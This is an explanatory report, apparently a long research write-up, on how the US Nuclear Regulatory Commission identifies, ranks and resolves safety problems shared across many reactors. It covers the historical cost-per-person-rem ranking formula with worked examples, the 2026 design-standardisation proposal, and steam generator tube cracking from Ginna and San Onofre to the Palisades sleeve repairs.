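The committee's review mainly guards against asking too much of plants. If the staff never propose a change that plants need, the committee has nothing to review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards partly fills this gap because it can start its own review of a generic matter.

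### How one defect might move through the system

Suppose an emergency diesel generator, which powers a plant's safety equipment when the grid fails, does not start in a test. Engineers trace the fault to a relay whose plastic base has cracked with age, and the supplier's records show that 30 reactors use the same model of relay.

The NRC would probably send an information notice within weeks, giving the model number and describing the crack. Licensees could then check their own relays, but the NRC would not receive the results.

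A second plant now finds cracked relays in both of its generators. A single cause could therefore disable all of a plant's emergency diesel generators, which is a good reason to issue a bulletin. The staff might ask every licensee to report within 30 days whether it has the relay, where it is installed and how it performed in tests, and to replace any that have cracked. If instead the cracks grew slowly and never affected more than one generator at a plant, a generic letter would be enough. The industry could then comment on the draft, and might point out that relays in cooler rooms last longer.

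The replies show that four of the 30 reactors have a generator that cannot start. Their licences already require working generators, so the NRC can enforce that requirement without a backfit analysis. At the other 26, the relays pass every test but will probably crack within ten years. The staff want the relays replaced soon, but the licences don't require it.

The owners of 20 of these reactors promise in their replies to replace the relays. The NRC could not impose the replacement by generic letter, but if an owner later broke this written commitment, the NRC could enforce it under the compliance exception without having to pass the cost test.

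The owners of the remaining six reactors refuse. If the NRC concludes that these plants lack adequate protection, it must require the replacement and can order it with immediate effect. If it concludes that they are adequately protected but could be safer, it has to show that the replacement would make them substantially safer and that this gain justifies the cost. That may be easy for a $50,000 relay that workers can change during a refuelling shutdown. But if a 1,000-megawatt reactor had to shut down for an extra two weeks for the same repair, it would lose about $13 million of output at $40 a megawatt-hour, and the NRC might not be able to justify the cost.

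A rule would make sense if the NRC wanted all present and future plants to replace ageing relays on a schedule. Making a rule would take too long to be the first response to cracked relays.

### The 2026 proposal on standard designs

Between June 2025 and May 2026, the Committee to Review Generic Requirements conducted one complex review, of a proposal to limit the NRC's own power to demand changes. President Trump had told the agency in Executive Order 14300 to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is under way. King reports that the committee worked to the order's accelerated schedule, found no backfit concerns and fully endorsed the staff's proposal. The endorsement is weak evidence that the proposal is good for safety, because the committee's main job is to stop unjustified demands on licensees and this proposal would reduce demands.

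The NRC proposes to remove one of its grounds for changing certified designs in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package it announced on 1 July 2026. The NRC certifies a design once so that companies can build copies without reopening settled questions. It restricts its own later changes to the design, much as the backfit rule restricts changes to a licensed plant. It can currently impose a change on any of seven grounds, and the package would delete the ground that the change contributes to "increased standardization". The other six include adequate protection, compliance and the correction of material errors. The NRC could therefore still make every owner of a design repair a dangerous shared flaw, but it could no longer impose a change only to keep the copies alike.

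The evidence comes from Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors that were the first to operate under this licensing process. The NRC approved nearly 200 licence amendments during their construction, some with exemptions from the certified design. For exemptions from the most important parts of the design, it had to consider whether the reasons for the change outweighed any loss of safety from reduced standardisation. It found that they always did, and concluded that making this comparison was a burden with little benefit.

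That is a fair reason to drop the test for changes that licensees request, but it applies much less to changes the NRC might want to impose. Both reactors are also on one site and have the same operator, so they cannot show how much copies of a design would diverge under different owners. Another part of the package would let licensees alter more of a certified design without prior approval if the changes meet set safety criteria. The NRC doesn't expect the resulting differences to cancel the benefits of standardisation, but it has no fleet of AP1000s on which to test that forecast.

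Identical plants are more likely to have the same faults, but one analysis and one repair can then serve them all. As the plants diverge, engineers first have to work out which ones still have the faulty feature, as they do with the older, custom-built fleet. The NRC has at least given future AP1000s a common starting point by renewing the design's certification in October 2026, which now incorporates lessons from Vogtle (gHale, 2026, *Reactor Design Certification Updated by NRC*).

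The package would also offer licensees a simpler set of quality assurance rules, under which the NRC would give up some of its oversight of suppliers "when appropriate" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The reduced oversight may matter more for shared faults than the change on standardisation, because one supplier can send the same defective part to plants of many designs.

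The public comment period on the package closed on 31 August. Chairman Nieh was aiming for the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major reactor rule to become final under the executive order was a separate one, on using test data from government reactor projects. The standardisation proposal was therefore still pending on that date. Of the reactors now running, it would directly affect only two, both at Vogtle.

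## How does the NRC rank shared problems by risk and cost?

The NRC's *Generic Issues Program Current and Historical Procedures* describes five ways the agency tried, between 1977 and 1983, to decide which shared problems to study first. In 1977 the staff used engineering judgement to sort issues by importance. Early in 1978 they regrouped them by type, which would not have shown which to study first. Later that year they tried four broad bands of risk, and in 1979 a points system that scored both safety and deadline pressure. The accident at Three Mile Island then raised many new issues, and the staff concluded that the points were too subjective. They replaced them with a formula, which the commissioners approved in late 1983.

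The staff used versions of that formula until June 1999 and published the results in a running catalogue, NUREG-0933. About 836 issues went through the programme in that time. Ranking was the second of six steps, after identification. The staff then worked out a resolution, imposed it on the plants, waited for licensees to carry it out and verified the work, usually by inspecting a sample. Licensees normally had two refuelling shutdowns, and no more than three years, to finish.

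The NRC did not rank some issues. It generally issued a bulletin or an order for problems serious enough that it would consider acting at once. Issues it had already named as unresolved safety issues had top priority without being ranked.

### The formula

The formula compares the cost of a repair with the radiation dose it would prevent:

R = C / (N × F × T × D)

- C is the total cost, in dollars, of developing the repair and making it at every affected plant.
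- N is the number of reactors affected.
- F is the accident frequency reduction, meaning how far the repair would lower the yearly chance of an accident at one reactor.
- T is the average number of years the affected plants have left to run.
- D is the dose to the public, in person-rem, if the accident happens.

R is therefore a price in dollars per person-rem, and a low R means good value.

F is the hardest term to estimate. The staff traced the failures that could lead from the fault to an accident and estimated the probability of each, including the chance that one cause would disable several pieces of equipment. They used licensees' event reports where they could, then earlier risk studies, and sometimes had only an engineer's judgement to go on. A contractor, Battelle's Pacific Northwest Laboratories, supplied many of the estimates.

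For D, the staff generally used doses calculated for the release types in a 1975 federal study of reactor accidents. They assumed an average site with the weather of Moline, Illinois, and 340 people per square mile out to 50 miles, or about 2.7 million people in total. One of the mid-range releases from a pressurized-water reactor gives a collective dose of 2.7 million person-rem, an average of about one rem per person.

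C includes the cost of the NRC's own work as well as the industry's. The staff priced a year of one person's time at $100,000 and a day of lost generation at $300,000. They could also subtract from C what the repair would save plant owners by making an accident less likely. They put the loss of a whole plant at about $2 billion.

### From a price to a rank

The NRC ranked issues HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or DROP. The staff were to resolve HIGH issues as early as practical. They planned to work on MEDIUM issues over the following years, as long as this did not interfere with work on the HIGH ones. The most important boundary was between MEDIUM and LOW, because the NRC stopped work on LOW issues and only checked from time to time for new information. DROP was for issues that had no merit, posed negligible risk or were already covered by another issue.

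The table shows the chart the staff used from September 1995. The first column is how much a repair would lower the core damage frequency.

| Reduction per reactor-year | R below $2,000 per person-rem | R above $2,000 per person-rem |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | HIGH | HIGH |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | HIGH | MEDIUM |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | MEDIUM | LOW |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | LOW | DROP |
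| Less than 1 in 10 million | DROP | DROP |

Cost could move an issue by only one rank, and it made no difference when the risk was very high or very low. For example, a trivial fault ranked DROP even if it was cheap to repair.

An issue could also rank higher if it affected many plants. According to the NRC's *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1993), when an issue affected more than 30 plants, the staff also considered the total risk at all of them. If a repair would lower that total by more than 3 in 1,000 a year, the issue ranked HIGH regardless of the repair's cost. For a fault at 100 reactors, a reduction of 3 in 100,000 a year at each would reach this level. That is just under a third of the limit for a single plant.

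### A worked example

Suppose 40 pressurized-water reactors have the same faulty valve and an average of 20 years left to run. Replacing the valve would lower the yearly chance of a serious accident at each reactor by 2 in 100,000. Such an accident would expose the public to 2.7 million person-rem.

Forty reactors running for 20 years make 800 reactor-years. At 0.00002 accidents prevented per reactor-year, that is 0.016 accidents prevented, or about a 1 in 60 chance of preventing one. Multiplying 0.016 by the dose per accident gives 43,200 person-rem.

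If new valves cost $60 million for all 40 reactors, R is about $1,390 per person-rem. The issue ranks HIGH because the reduction in risk falls in the second row of the table and R is below $2,000. If the valves cost $120 million, R is about $2,780 and the issue ranks MEDIUM. The total reduction for the 40 reactors, 8 in 10,000 a year, is too small to change either rank.

The staff could have subtracted the averted loss of the plants from the cost of repair. By a simple calculation, that loss is 0.016 times $2 billion, or $32 million. The more expensive repair would then have a net cost of $88 million and an R of about $2,040, slightly too high for a HIGH rank.

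The rank would also have depended on the date. The NRC's *Priority Ranking Numerical Thresholds Used in Prioritizations Completed Before June 30, 1993* sets out an older, stricter scale, on which an issue always ranked HIGH if its risk was above 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The faulty valve would have exceeded that threshold, so both versions of the repair would have ranked HIGH. In mid-1993 the NRC raised the threshold tenfold, to the 1 in 10,000 shown in the table. The cost limit was then $1,000 per person-rem, so both versions would have ranked MEDIUM. The commissioners doubled the cost limit on 18 September 1995, which would have returned the $60 million repair to HIGH.

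### Why the NRC raised the thresholds

The staff had reviewed the issues they had resolved and found that only 3 of the 27 MEDIUM issues, and about half of the HIGH ones, had led to a decision to take regulatory action. The NRC believed it had spent resources on many issues without improving safety. It added that licensees had often made voluntary improvements while an issue was open, though for MEDIUM issues these were usually marginal.

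This was a sensible use of ten years' experience, but it could reveal only issues that had been ranked too high. If the staff had wrongly ranked an issue LOW in 1985, they would have stopped work on it and would not have counted it among the resolved issues. A decision against action does not prove that an issue was unimportant either, because proposed repairs beyond adequate protection also had to pass the backfit rule's cost test. The staff did promise to pay more attention to uncertainty and special circumstances, so they would notice when an issue deserved a higher rank than the formula gave it.

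### How far to trust the numbers

The staff called the calculated values "an aid to judgment" and wrote that their criteria were "neither rigorous nor precise". They claimed only that the method was systematic and that anyone could see the reasons for a ranking. Staff elsewhere in the NRC reviewed each analysis before an office director approved it. The industry, the public and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards could comment after publication, and the staff considered those comments if they reassessed the issue.

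The uncertainty in F alone can change an issue's rank. If the true reduction for the faulty valve were ten times smaller, the $60 million repair would cost about $13,900 per person-rem and the issue would rank LOW. If it were ten times larger, the issue would rank HIGH whatever the repair cost. Errors of that size are quite possible for rare accidents. The staff partly allowed for them by making the bands wide, with a factor of 100 between the risks typical of HIGH and LOW. When estimates were very uncertain, the staff generally chose a cautious one, so they were more likely to overstate a risk than understate it.

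Averages can also mislead. Suppose the staff think the new valves are equally likely to prevent 10,000 or 76,400 person-rem. The average is 43,200, which gives the same R of $1,390 as before and ranks the issue HIGH. But the repair would cost $6,000 per person-rem in the first case and $785 in the second. Averaging those two costs gives about $3,390, which ranks the issue MEDIUM. The guidelines warned staff that the two methods give different results when the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

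The staff assessed each issue as if it were the only one. If two repairs could each prevent the same accident, the staff credited both with preventing it, even though making one repair would reduce the benefit of the other. The NRC acknowledged that the risks of all its issues probably added up to more than the estimated total risk of running the plants. The overlap was worst for human error, which plays a part in almost every accident sequence. The risk reductions credited to separate human error issues may have added up to twice the total risk from human error. This double counting matters less for ranking issues than for deciding how many to pursue.

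The cost comparison was also rough. The staff estimated costs in 1982 dollars, but the $2,000 limit dates from 1995, and US consumer prices rose by more than half in between. Unless someone adjusted the figures, repairs looked cheaper against the new limit than they were, an error that would have favoured safety.

Leaving out damage to property beyond the plant had the opposite effect. The staff argued that reliable figures did not exist and that their cautious dose estimates were an adequate substitute. But an accident that made a town uninhabitable while giving its people small doses would have looked mild. The standard figures also left out the dose from eating contaminated food, because the staff assumed that the authorities would keep it off the market, and no separate figure covered the farmers' losses. The staff could consider such effects separately when they seemed unusual.

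Delay lowers an issue's rank because T shrinks every year the issue waits. If the NRC took ten years to settle the faulty valve issue, the plants would have ten years left instead of 20, and the $60 million repair would cost $2,780 per person-rem. The issue would drop from HIGH to MEDIUM even though the valve was no safer. The guidelines recognised a similar effect, noting that a design change that is cheap before construction becomes extremely expensive once the plant is built.

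Longer licences can raise an issue's rank. The formula assumed that plants would close after 40 years, but the NRC has since renewed many licences for another 20. With 40 years left instead of 20, even the $120 million repair would rank HIGH. From April 1994 the staff had to consider renewal when they ranked an issue.

The staff could overrule the formula for reasons listed in the guidelines, including the loss of a whole layer of defence in depth, harm to workers making the repair, and acute disagreement among experts. When there was great doubt, the staff generally gave the highest reasonable rank. But a HIGH rank didn't ensure a quick result. The clogging of emergency cooling strainers had a HIGH rank and still took decades to settle.

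### From ranking to screening

In June 1999 the NRC replaced the ranking with a screening process, set out in an internal rulebook called Management Directive 6.4. A panel asked whether an issue might concern adequate protection, a substantial gain in safety or an unnecessary burden on licensees. If it concerned none of these, the panel could close it or send it to another programme. Risk and cost thresholds remained as guidance, but the NRC dropped the four ranks and treated every issue that passed the screening as highly significant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2001) reviewed the final version and expected it to work, subject to changes after a trial.

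The old ranks still have one legal use. A company applying to certify a new reactor design must propose solutions to the relevant unresolved safety issues and to the HIGH and MEDIUM issues in the catalogue. For this purpose, the NRC treats a newer issue as HIGH if it passes both screening and assessment. A designer can therefore ignore an issue that the staff ranked LOW in the 1980s, unless another rule covers it.

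The NRC revised the directive several times. In 2005 it simplified how people submit issues, as a review of the corrosion at Davis-Besse had recommended (the NRC's *Generic Issues Program*). In 2007 the staff proposed larger changes. The programme would exclude an issue if establishing its risk required long studies or experiments. Issues that other programmes could handle, particularly high-risk ones, would go to those programmes. The generic issues programme's work on an issue would end once it had identified a regulatory solution, which another office would carry out.

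The rule on long studies nearly reversed the earlier approach. Before 1999, unusually large uncertainty was a reason to rank an issue HIGH if the worst plausible estimate was serious, but now it can be a reason to exclude the issue. There is a practical case for this, because a programme with deadlines is poorly suited to open-ended research. But someone else then has to do the research, and the programme does not publicly track the issues it excludes.

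The current version dates from January 2015. It cut the number of stages from five to three, and the NRC's *Generic Issues Program* (2015) gives a target for each:

| Stage | What happens | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Staff check for immediate danger, and a panel applies the seven entry criteria | 9 to 18 months |
| Assessment | A team studies the risk and whether regulatory action is justified | 1 to 3 years |
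| Regulatory office implementation | The responsible office gathers information from licensees and requires changes if necessary | 5 to 10 years |

An issue that met every target would take about 7 to 14.5 years, so the staff must record at the start why plants can keep running in the meantime.

The 2015 revision also moved the point at which the NRC counts a proposal as a generic issue from the end of screening to the end of assessment. Under the target times, assessment ends 21 months to four and a half years after someone submits the proposal.

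### No generic issues in 2025

In its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to September 2025, the NRC told Congress that it had no generic issues. It had said the same in its report for the previous six months. An NRC list for designers of new reactors still describes two issues, on earthquakes and on floods from failed dams, as open in the implementation stage, but this is probably out of date. The NRC also issues quarterly reports, and the table of contents of its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 lists no section on generic issues.

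One explanation for the empty list is that the fleet has matured. Engineers have had decades to find its design faults, and very few new reactors have started up that could introduce others. The fall in precursor events since 2000 fits this account.

The other explanation is that the NRC now handles shared problems elsewhere. One objective of the 2015 directive is to channel issues to "appropriate agency programs". The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Screening and Assessment of Proposed Generic Issues* (2019) examined the six proposals submitted between October 2014 and January 2018. The NRC had closed five because they did not meet all seven criteria. The sixth, about violent electrical faults in equipment containing aluminium, had gone on to assessment, and the NRC was running tests in which such equipment exploded.

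People proposed only six issues in a little over three years, while the NRC processed 836 between 1983 and 1999, though many of those were a backlog from the 1970s and Three Mile Island. Screening cannot explain why so few were proposed, because it happens after a proposal is made. Proposals could be rare because the fleet is safer, or because staff have learned that most proposals fail and that other programmes are quicker.

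Shared problems continued while the list of generic issues was empty. In February 2025 the NRC sent licensees an information notice about programmes for repairing and replacing certain components. The wording of some licensees' programmes did not match the methods the agency had approved. The problem was modest, and a notice was probably the right response, but it involved more than one plant and was never counted as a generic issue.

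The agency has also made it easier to close small problems one plant at a time. In May 2025 it expanded its process for quickly settling issues of very low safety significance to include cases where it is unclear whether a plant has broken a requirement. At a single plant, this saves effort and adds little risk. But the old formula multiplied the risk at one reactor by the number of reactors that shared it, and an inspector closing a case at one plant has no reason to make that calculation.

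## Why did steam generator tubes degrade across the fleet?

In the early 1970s, every pressurized-water reactor in the United States but one had steam generator tubes of mill-annealed Alloy 600, a nickel alloy with one standard heat treatment. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Steam Generator Tube Issues*, the chemistry of the water around the tubes was thinning their walls. Owners changed the chemistry and the thinning almost stopped, but the tubes then began to dent, and many later cracked.

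A steam generator can be 70 feet tall and holds between 3,000 and 16,000 tubes, each about three-quarters of an inch across. The tube walls are thin so that heat passes through easily. *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (Poole, 2025) records that each of the two generators at Palisades has 8,219 tubes with walls 0.042 inches (about a millimetre) thick. The walls also have to hold back radioactive water at more than twice the pressure of the water outside the tubes.

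A broken tube lets reactor water into the second circuit, whose steam pipes lead out of the containment to the turbine. If pressure in the damaged steam generator rises far enough, its safety valves release steam outdoors. Operators normally stop the leak by lowering the reactor's pressure to match that of the damaged generator. If they could not stop it, the leak might eventually empty the emergency storage tank and leave the core without cooling, because none of the leaked water reaches the sump, where the emergency pumps could reuse it. Before a plant can run, its owner must show that one ruptured tube would not expose people beyond the fence to more than the permitted dose.

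### How one remedy led to the next problem

Many plants originally added phosphates to the water in the secondary circuit to control its acidity and prevent scale. The phosphates collected in sludge around the tubes, where boiling concentrated them until they corroded and thinned the tube walls, a process engineers call wastage. In the mid-1970s most owners switched to volatile chemicals such as ammonia, which leave no solids.

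The phosphates had also protected the water against impurities, such as chlorides from leaking condensers. Without the phosphates, acidic water could form in the narrow gaps where the tubes passed through their carbon steel support plates. As the plates corroded, the corrosion products filled the gaps and squeezed the tubes. This process, called denting, damaged tubes whose own metal had not corroded. Owners controlled it by keeping impurities out of the water.

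The next problem was stress corrosion cracking, which needs a susceptible metal, tensile stress and a corrosive environment together. Mill-annealed Alloy 600 was susceptible, and manufacturing and denting had left parts of the tubes under stress. Cracks grew from the inside at tight bends and near the thick plate that anchors the tube ends, and from the outside where deposits trapped impurities against the metal. The change in water chemistry only partly explains the cracking. These cracks can take years to grow large enough for inspectors to detect, so stopping wastage also kept tubes in service long enough for cracks to appear. Vendors had also used Alloy 600 for nozzles in reactor vessel heads, and some of those later cracked.

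Wear is mechanical. Flowing water and steam make tubes vibrate and rub against their supports, each other or loose objects, and better water chemistry does little to prevent the wear.

### Ruptures and an early "resolution"

Several of these mechanisms caused ruptures. A tube thinned by wastage failed at Point Beach in Wisconsin in 1975. At Surry in Virginia in 1976, a U-shaped tube cracked at the bend after denting distorted a support plate and pulled the tube's two legs together.

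The largest leak of the period was at Ginna, near Rochester, New York, on 25 January 1982, when water escaped at up to about 760 gallons a minute. A piece of steel plate left in the generator after earlier work had battered the outer tubes. Workers had plugged the damaged tubes without finding the plate, and the plugged tubes then broke and rubbed against their neighbours until one burst. A relief valve on the pressurizer stuck open during the recovery, as at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, but the operators at Ginna promptly closed the backup valve on the same line.

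The NRC already had three unresolved safety issues on tubes: A-3 for Westinghouse, A-4 for Combustion Engineering and A-5 for Babcock & Wilcox. After Ginna, the staff combined the work on them, recommended improvements in a 1985 generic letter, and closed all three in 1988 without new requirements.

Critics thought the NRC had resolved the issues in name only. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, published in 1996, counted ruptures at six plants since 1988. That figure is probably too high, because the usual list of US ruptures has only two in those years, at McGuire in 1989 and Palo Verde in 1993. The group may have included smaller leaks. The critics' objection still holds, because the NRC closed the issues while tubes across the fleet were cracking.

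### When to plug a tube

Inspectors look for flaws with eddy-current testing. They pass a probe containing a coil through the tube, and alternating current in the coil induces currents in the metal. A flaw disturbs those currents and changes the probe's signal. Licences generally required owners to repair or plug a tube if a flaw went deeper than 40 per cent of the wall's thickness. Plugging both ends takes the tube out of service and slightly reduces the generator's capacity.

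The NRC's *Issue 163* explains that the 40 per cent limit was meant for tubes whose walls corrosion had thinned evenly, so it suited wastage better than cracking. In 1991 inspectors at the Trojan plant in Oregon found hundreds of signs of cracks where tubes passed through support plates, and similar signs were later found at other Westinghouse plants. Eddy-current tests could not measure the depth of these cracks accurately, so owners had to treat every crack they detected as too deep. At some plants this would have meant plugging thousands of tubes, which might have made the generators unusable before replacements arrived.

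Owners removed some cracked tubes and tested them. The cracks were short, lay within the three-quarter-inch thickness of the support plate, and often consisted of separate segments. Some tubes still had the required strength even though a segment went right through the wall. Tubes that had given a weak signal, measured in volts, tended to be strong and to leak little.

The NRC therefore let owners use voltage in place of depth for this kind of crack, first temporarily at Trojan in 1992, then more generally through Generic Letter 95-05 in August 1995. A three-quarter-inch tube could stay in service with a signal of up to 1 volt, and a seven-eighths-inch tube with up to 2 volts. A tube with a higher signal, up to a calculated ceiling, could stay only if a second inspection with a rotating probe did not confirm the crack.

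The owner also had to show that if a main steam line broke, the chance of one or more tubes bursting would be below 1 in 100. For this calculation, the owner had to assume that inspectors found only 60 per cent of the cracks, so if they found 300, the calculation started with 500. The NRC approved the voltage criteria for 27 reactors.

### Hopenfeld's dissent

Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer on the NRC staff, had filed a differing professional opinion on 3 December 1991, while the agency was considering the change at Trojan. If a steam line broke outside the containment, pressure around the tubes would fall sharply while pressure inside them stayed high. Hopenfeld argued that many cracked tubes could then leak at once, through an opening that operators could not isolate. The reactor might lose its own coolant and the whole emergency supply, and the core could melt. He also said that inspectors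 could not reliably detect the cracks.

The NRC made this a generic issue in June 1992 and ranked it HIGH in 1997. A panel from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) replied in February 2001, more than nine years after Hopenfeld wrote. The panel found that the voltage criteria were adequate in their general features and that the methods for estimating bursts and leaks were conservative. It concluded that running a plant with known small flaws in its tubes "need not be risk significant" if the owner managed the risk properly.

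The panel was less satisfied with the evidence. For seven-eighths-inch tubes, voltage poorly predicted how much a crack would leak, and the panel wanted a much better set of test data. It also wanted the staff to check whether cracks were growing as predicted, and thought that the exceptions the staff had granted needed more complete risk analyses. The staff never found out why the data for the larger tubes fit the correlation so poorly. They argued that their method still overstated leakage, because it assumed that cracks with weak signals leaked at the average rate when no correlation could be shown. The committee still believed that nobody should use the leakage correlation for those tubes, but it agreed that the 2-volt limit was conservative enough to close the matter.

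On 15 February 2000, a year before the panel replied, a tube ruptured at Indian Point 2, north of New York City, and leaked about 150 gallons a minute. The crack had started inside a tight bend, and inspectors had missed it in 1997. The rupture showed that inspectors could miss a crack serious enough to burst a tube. It did not test Hopenfeld's accident scenario, because it involved only one tube, away from the support-plate cracks in the dispute, and no steam line had broken.

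Nine years is far too long to settle a question about core damage. But this differing opinion depended on test data that could not have been collected in the few weeks the NRC now allows for one.

### From industry promise to licence condition

The NRC had planned a rule on tube inspections, but dropped it in 1997 after concluding from its own analysis that a rule was unnecessary. Its staff planned to issue a generic letter instead. On 1 December 1997 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the staff that all owners of pressurized-water reactors had agreed among themselves to follow a programme called NEI 97-06. The programme resembled the NRC's draft guidance, and the NRC then put its letter on hold.

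Under the old licences, an owner could inspect the required number of tubes, plug every one over the limit and still have tubes that were too weak. NEI 97-06 made the strength of the tubes the goal. After each inspection, engineers check whether the tubes kept their safety margins since the previous one and forecast whether they will keep them until the next. A tube must be able to withstand three times the normal pressure difference across its wall, and 1.4 times the difference in the worst accident the plant is designed for. Licences also typically require a prompt shutdown if leakage during operation exceeds 150 gallons a day, which is about one 7,000th of the peak rate at Ginna.

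Writing the programme into every licence took almost ten years. In Generic Letter 2004-01, the NRC asked owners whether their inspection methods could find the kinds of flaw likely at each part of a tube. In May 2005 it approved standard licence wording based on the industry programme, and in Generic Letter 2006-01 it asked owners to change their licences to match. All of them applied for the change, and the new terms were in force everywhere by 30 September 2007. The NRC did not have to justify a backfit because the owners had volunteered, and it could now enforce a programme that had begun as an agreement among companies.

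Ruptures and forced shutdowns became much rarer. The NRC attributes much of this to better inspection, because plants with the old tubes also had fewer leaks even though their tubes continued to crack. That inference is reasonable, though cleaner water probably helped too. Between 2000 and 2009, inspectors still missed flaws that left tubes below the required margins at Indian Point 2, Comanche Peak 1 and Oconee 2.

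### New tubes for old

The more lasting remedy was to replace the generators. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 39 plants did so because of tube damage. Manufacturers first improved Alloy 600 with an extra heat treatment, then moved to Alloy 690, which contains more chromium and resists corrosion better. At the end of 2003, 25 of 69 pressurized-water reactors still had mill-annealed Alloy 600 tubes, and 27 had Alloy 690. By June 2024, 73 per cent of pressurized-water reactors, or about 46 of 63, had Alloy 690.

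The first American generators with Alloy 690 tubes entered service in 1989, and the NRC's inspection manual lists wear as the only damage found in them. In 2021 the agency allowed longer intervals between inspections for Alloy 690 and for heat-treated Alloy 600.

### San Onofre

The new alloy did not protect San Onofre. Southern California Edison had replaced the steam generators in Units 2 and 3 in 2010 and 2011. Alloy 690 conducts heat slightly less well than Alloy 600, and each new generator had 9,727 tubes, up from 9,350. In January 2012, after less than a year of operation and before its first scheduled tube inspection, Unit 3 began to leak roughly 75 gallons a day, half the usual limit for shutting down.

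Inspectors then found tubes that had worn against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. The manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had used a computer model that badly underestimated the speed of the steam near the top of the generator. The real flow made the tubes vibrate in a direction that their supports barely restrained. Unit 2, already shut for refuelling, also had unexpected wear. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison closed both permanently in 2013.

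The flaw was in the design analysis, so testing the metal would not have exposed it. Both units had the flaw because they used generators of the same design.

### Palisades

The steam generators at Palisades, the Michigan plant that Holtec is trying to restart, were replaced in about 1990, but their tubes are still made of the old alloy, mill-annealed Alloy 600. Workers plugged 617 tubes before the generators entered service because the vendor expected wear, and successive owners plugged another 542 while the plant ran. Only 63 of those 542 came from the autumn 2020 inspection, the last before the plant closed. Entergy, the owner at the time, did not inspect the tubes when it shut the plant in May 2022 because it expected never to run it again.

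Holtec began inspecting the tubes in 2024. The ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025) states that 1,032 of 16,438 tubes were degraded. Most of the damage was cracking that started on the outside of the tubes at the horizontal supports, where inspectors found more than 1,200 cracks. Plugging every affected tube would have put one generator over its design limit of 15 per cent of tubes plugged.

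Holtec instead asked to install sleeves, which are short lengths of Alloy 690 tube expanded into place inside the old tubes. It installed almost 3,000, according to the transcript in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2025). About 900 of the sleeves cover existing cracks. The rest are in the same tubes, at supports where the tubes may crack later, because a sleeve blocks access to the tube above it. Ten to twelve sleeves restrict the flow about as much as one plug, so the two generators now count as 11.1 and 6.4 per cent plugged. Holtec also reopened about half of the tubes that had been plugged before the generators entered service, and put those that passed inspection back into use.

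The NRC approved the sleeves on 30 October 2025. Under the conditions Poole sets out, Holtec must inspect every sleeved tube by the end of the next refuelling shutdown and at least half of them at each later shutdown, and no sleeve may stay in service for more than ten years.

Engineers disagree about when the cracks grew. The advisory committee was concerned that uncontrolled water chemistry during the long shutdown had made cracking worse. Arnold Gundersen, an expert for groups opposing the restart, blamed much of the damage on Holtec's failure to store the generators full of treated water. Paul Klein of the NRC staff told the committee in December 2025 that most of the growth had probably happened while the plant was running. About six in ten cracks were at the two lowest supports on the hot side, where the tubes are hottest, although the thickest deposits were higher up. Analysts who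 rechecked earlier inspection data also found faint signals at the same places.

If Klein is right, the cracks were already growing in 2020, and the forecast made after that year's inspection was badly wrong. Klein said the owner had "clearly under-predicted" the amount of cracking. The previous forecast assumed that cracks deepened by an average of 3 per cent of the wall for each year at full power. Holtec's new forecast uses 9 per cent, based on treating every crack as just too small to detect in 2020 and fully grown by the time the plant closed. It also leaves out any benefit from a chemical cleaning that removed thousands of pounds of deposits. Even so, the version the staff had reviewed by December met the strength requirement at the supports by only a small margin, for one and a half years at full power. The staff had asked how well it covered the fastest-growing cracks, which matter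 more for a rupture than the average.

The forecast comes from simulating the whole set of tubes thousands of times and recording the weakest tube in each run. In 95 per cent of runs, that tube must withstand three times the normal pressure difference. Blind (2025) objected in *Comment on Holtec's Use of 95/50 Probability Criteria* that Holtec had to show this with only 50 per cent confidence, whereas a 95 per cent standard would require more margin for uncertainty. The staff answered that 50 per cent had been the industry's standard for tube strength for about 20 years, with no ruptures since its general adoption, and that the stricter test usually applied to leakage or radiation doses. That record is good, but a forecast at Palisades has just failed, so confidence in the inputs matters more there than at most plants. The strongest evidence for Holtec is that workers pressure-tested 23 of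 the worst flaws and none leaked or burst.

Five groups, including Beyond Nuclear, argued that Holtec should have to replace the generators. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) upheld a licensing board's refusal to hold a hearing. The commissioners ruled that the case concerned only whether the sleeves were a safe repair, and that the choice between repair and replacement was a business decision for the licensee. That left the wider question of whether the generators were fit to run mainly to Holtec's forecast and the NRC staff's review of it. The final version of the forecast is Fleming's *Final Operational Assessment of Palisades Steam Generators for Cycle 29* (2026), which the NRC released on 27 March.

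Symonds (2026) reported in *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* that in September 2026 Holtec was aiming to restart the plant early in 2027. By 30 November the reactor was in cold shutdown, below 200 degrees Fahrenheit and at atmospheric pressure, according to World Nuclear News. Holtec still has to finish testing and bring the cooling system up to its normal temperature and pressure. The advisory committee has told NRC inspectors to look closely at any sign of increased leakage through the tubes for as long as the plant runs with these generators.

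## How did regulator and industry control cracking in boiling-water reactors?

Boiling-water reactors (BWRs) have no steam generators, but their stainless steel pipes cracked too. By January 1988, inspectors had found significant numbers of cracked welds at almost every BWR running in the United States (NRC, 1988, Generic Letter 88-01). The cause was again stress corrosion cracking, which requires susceptible metal, stress and corrosive water. The cracks ran along the boundaries between the metal's grains, close to the welds.

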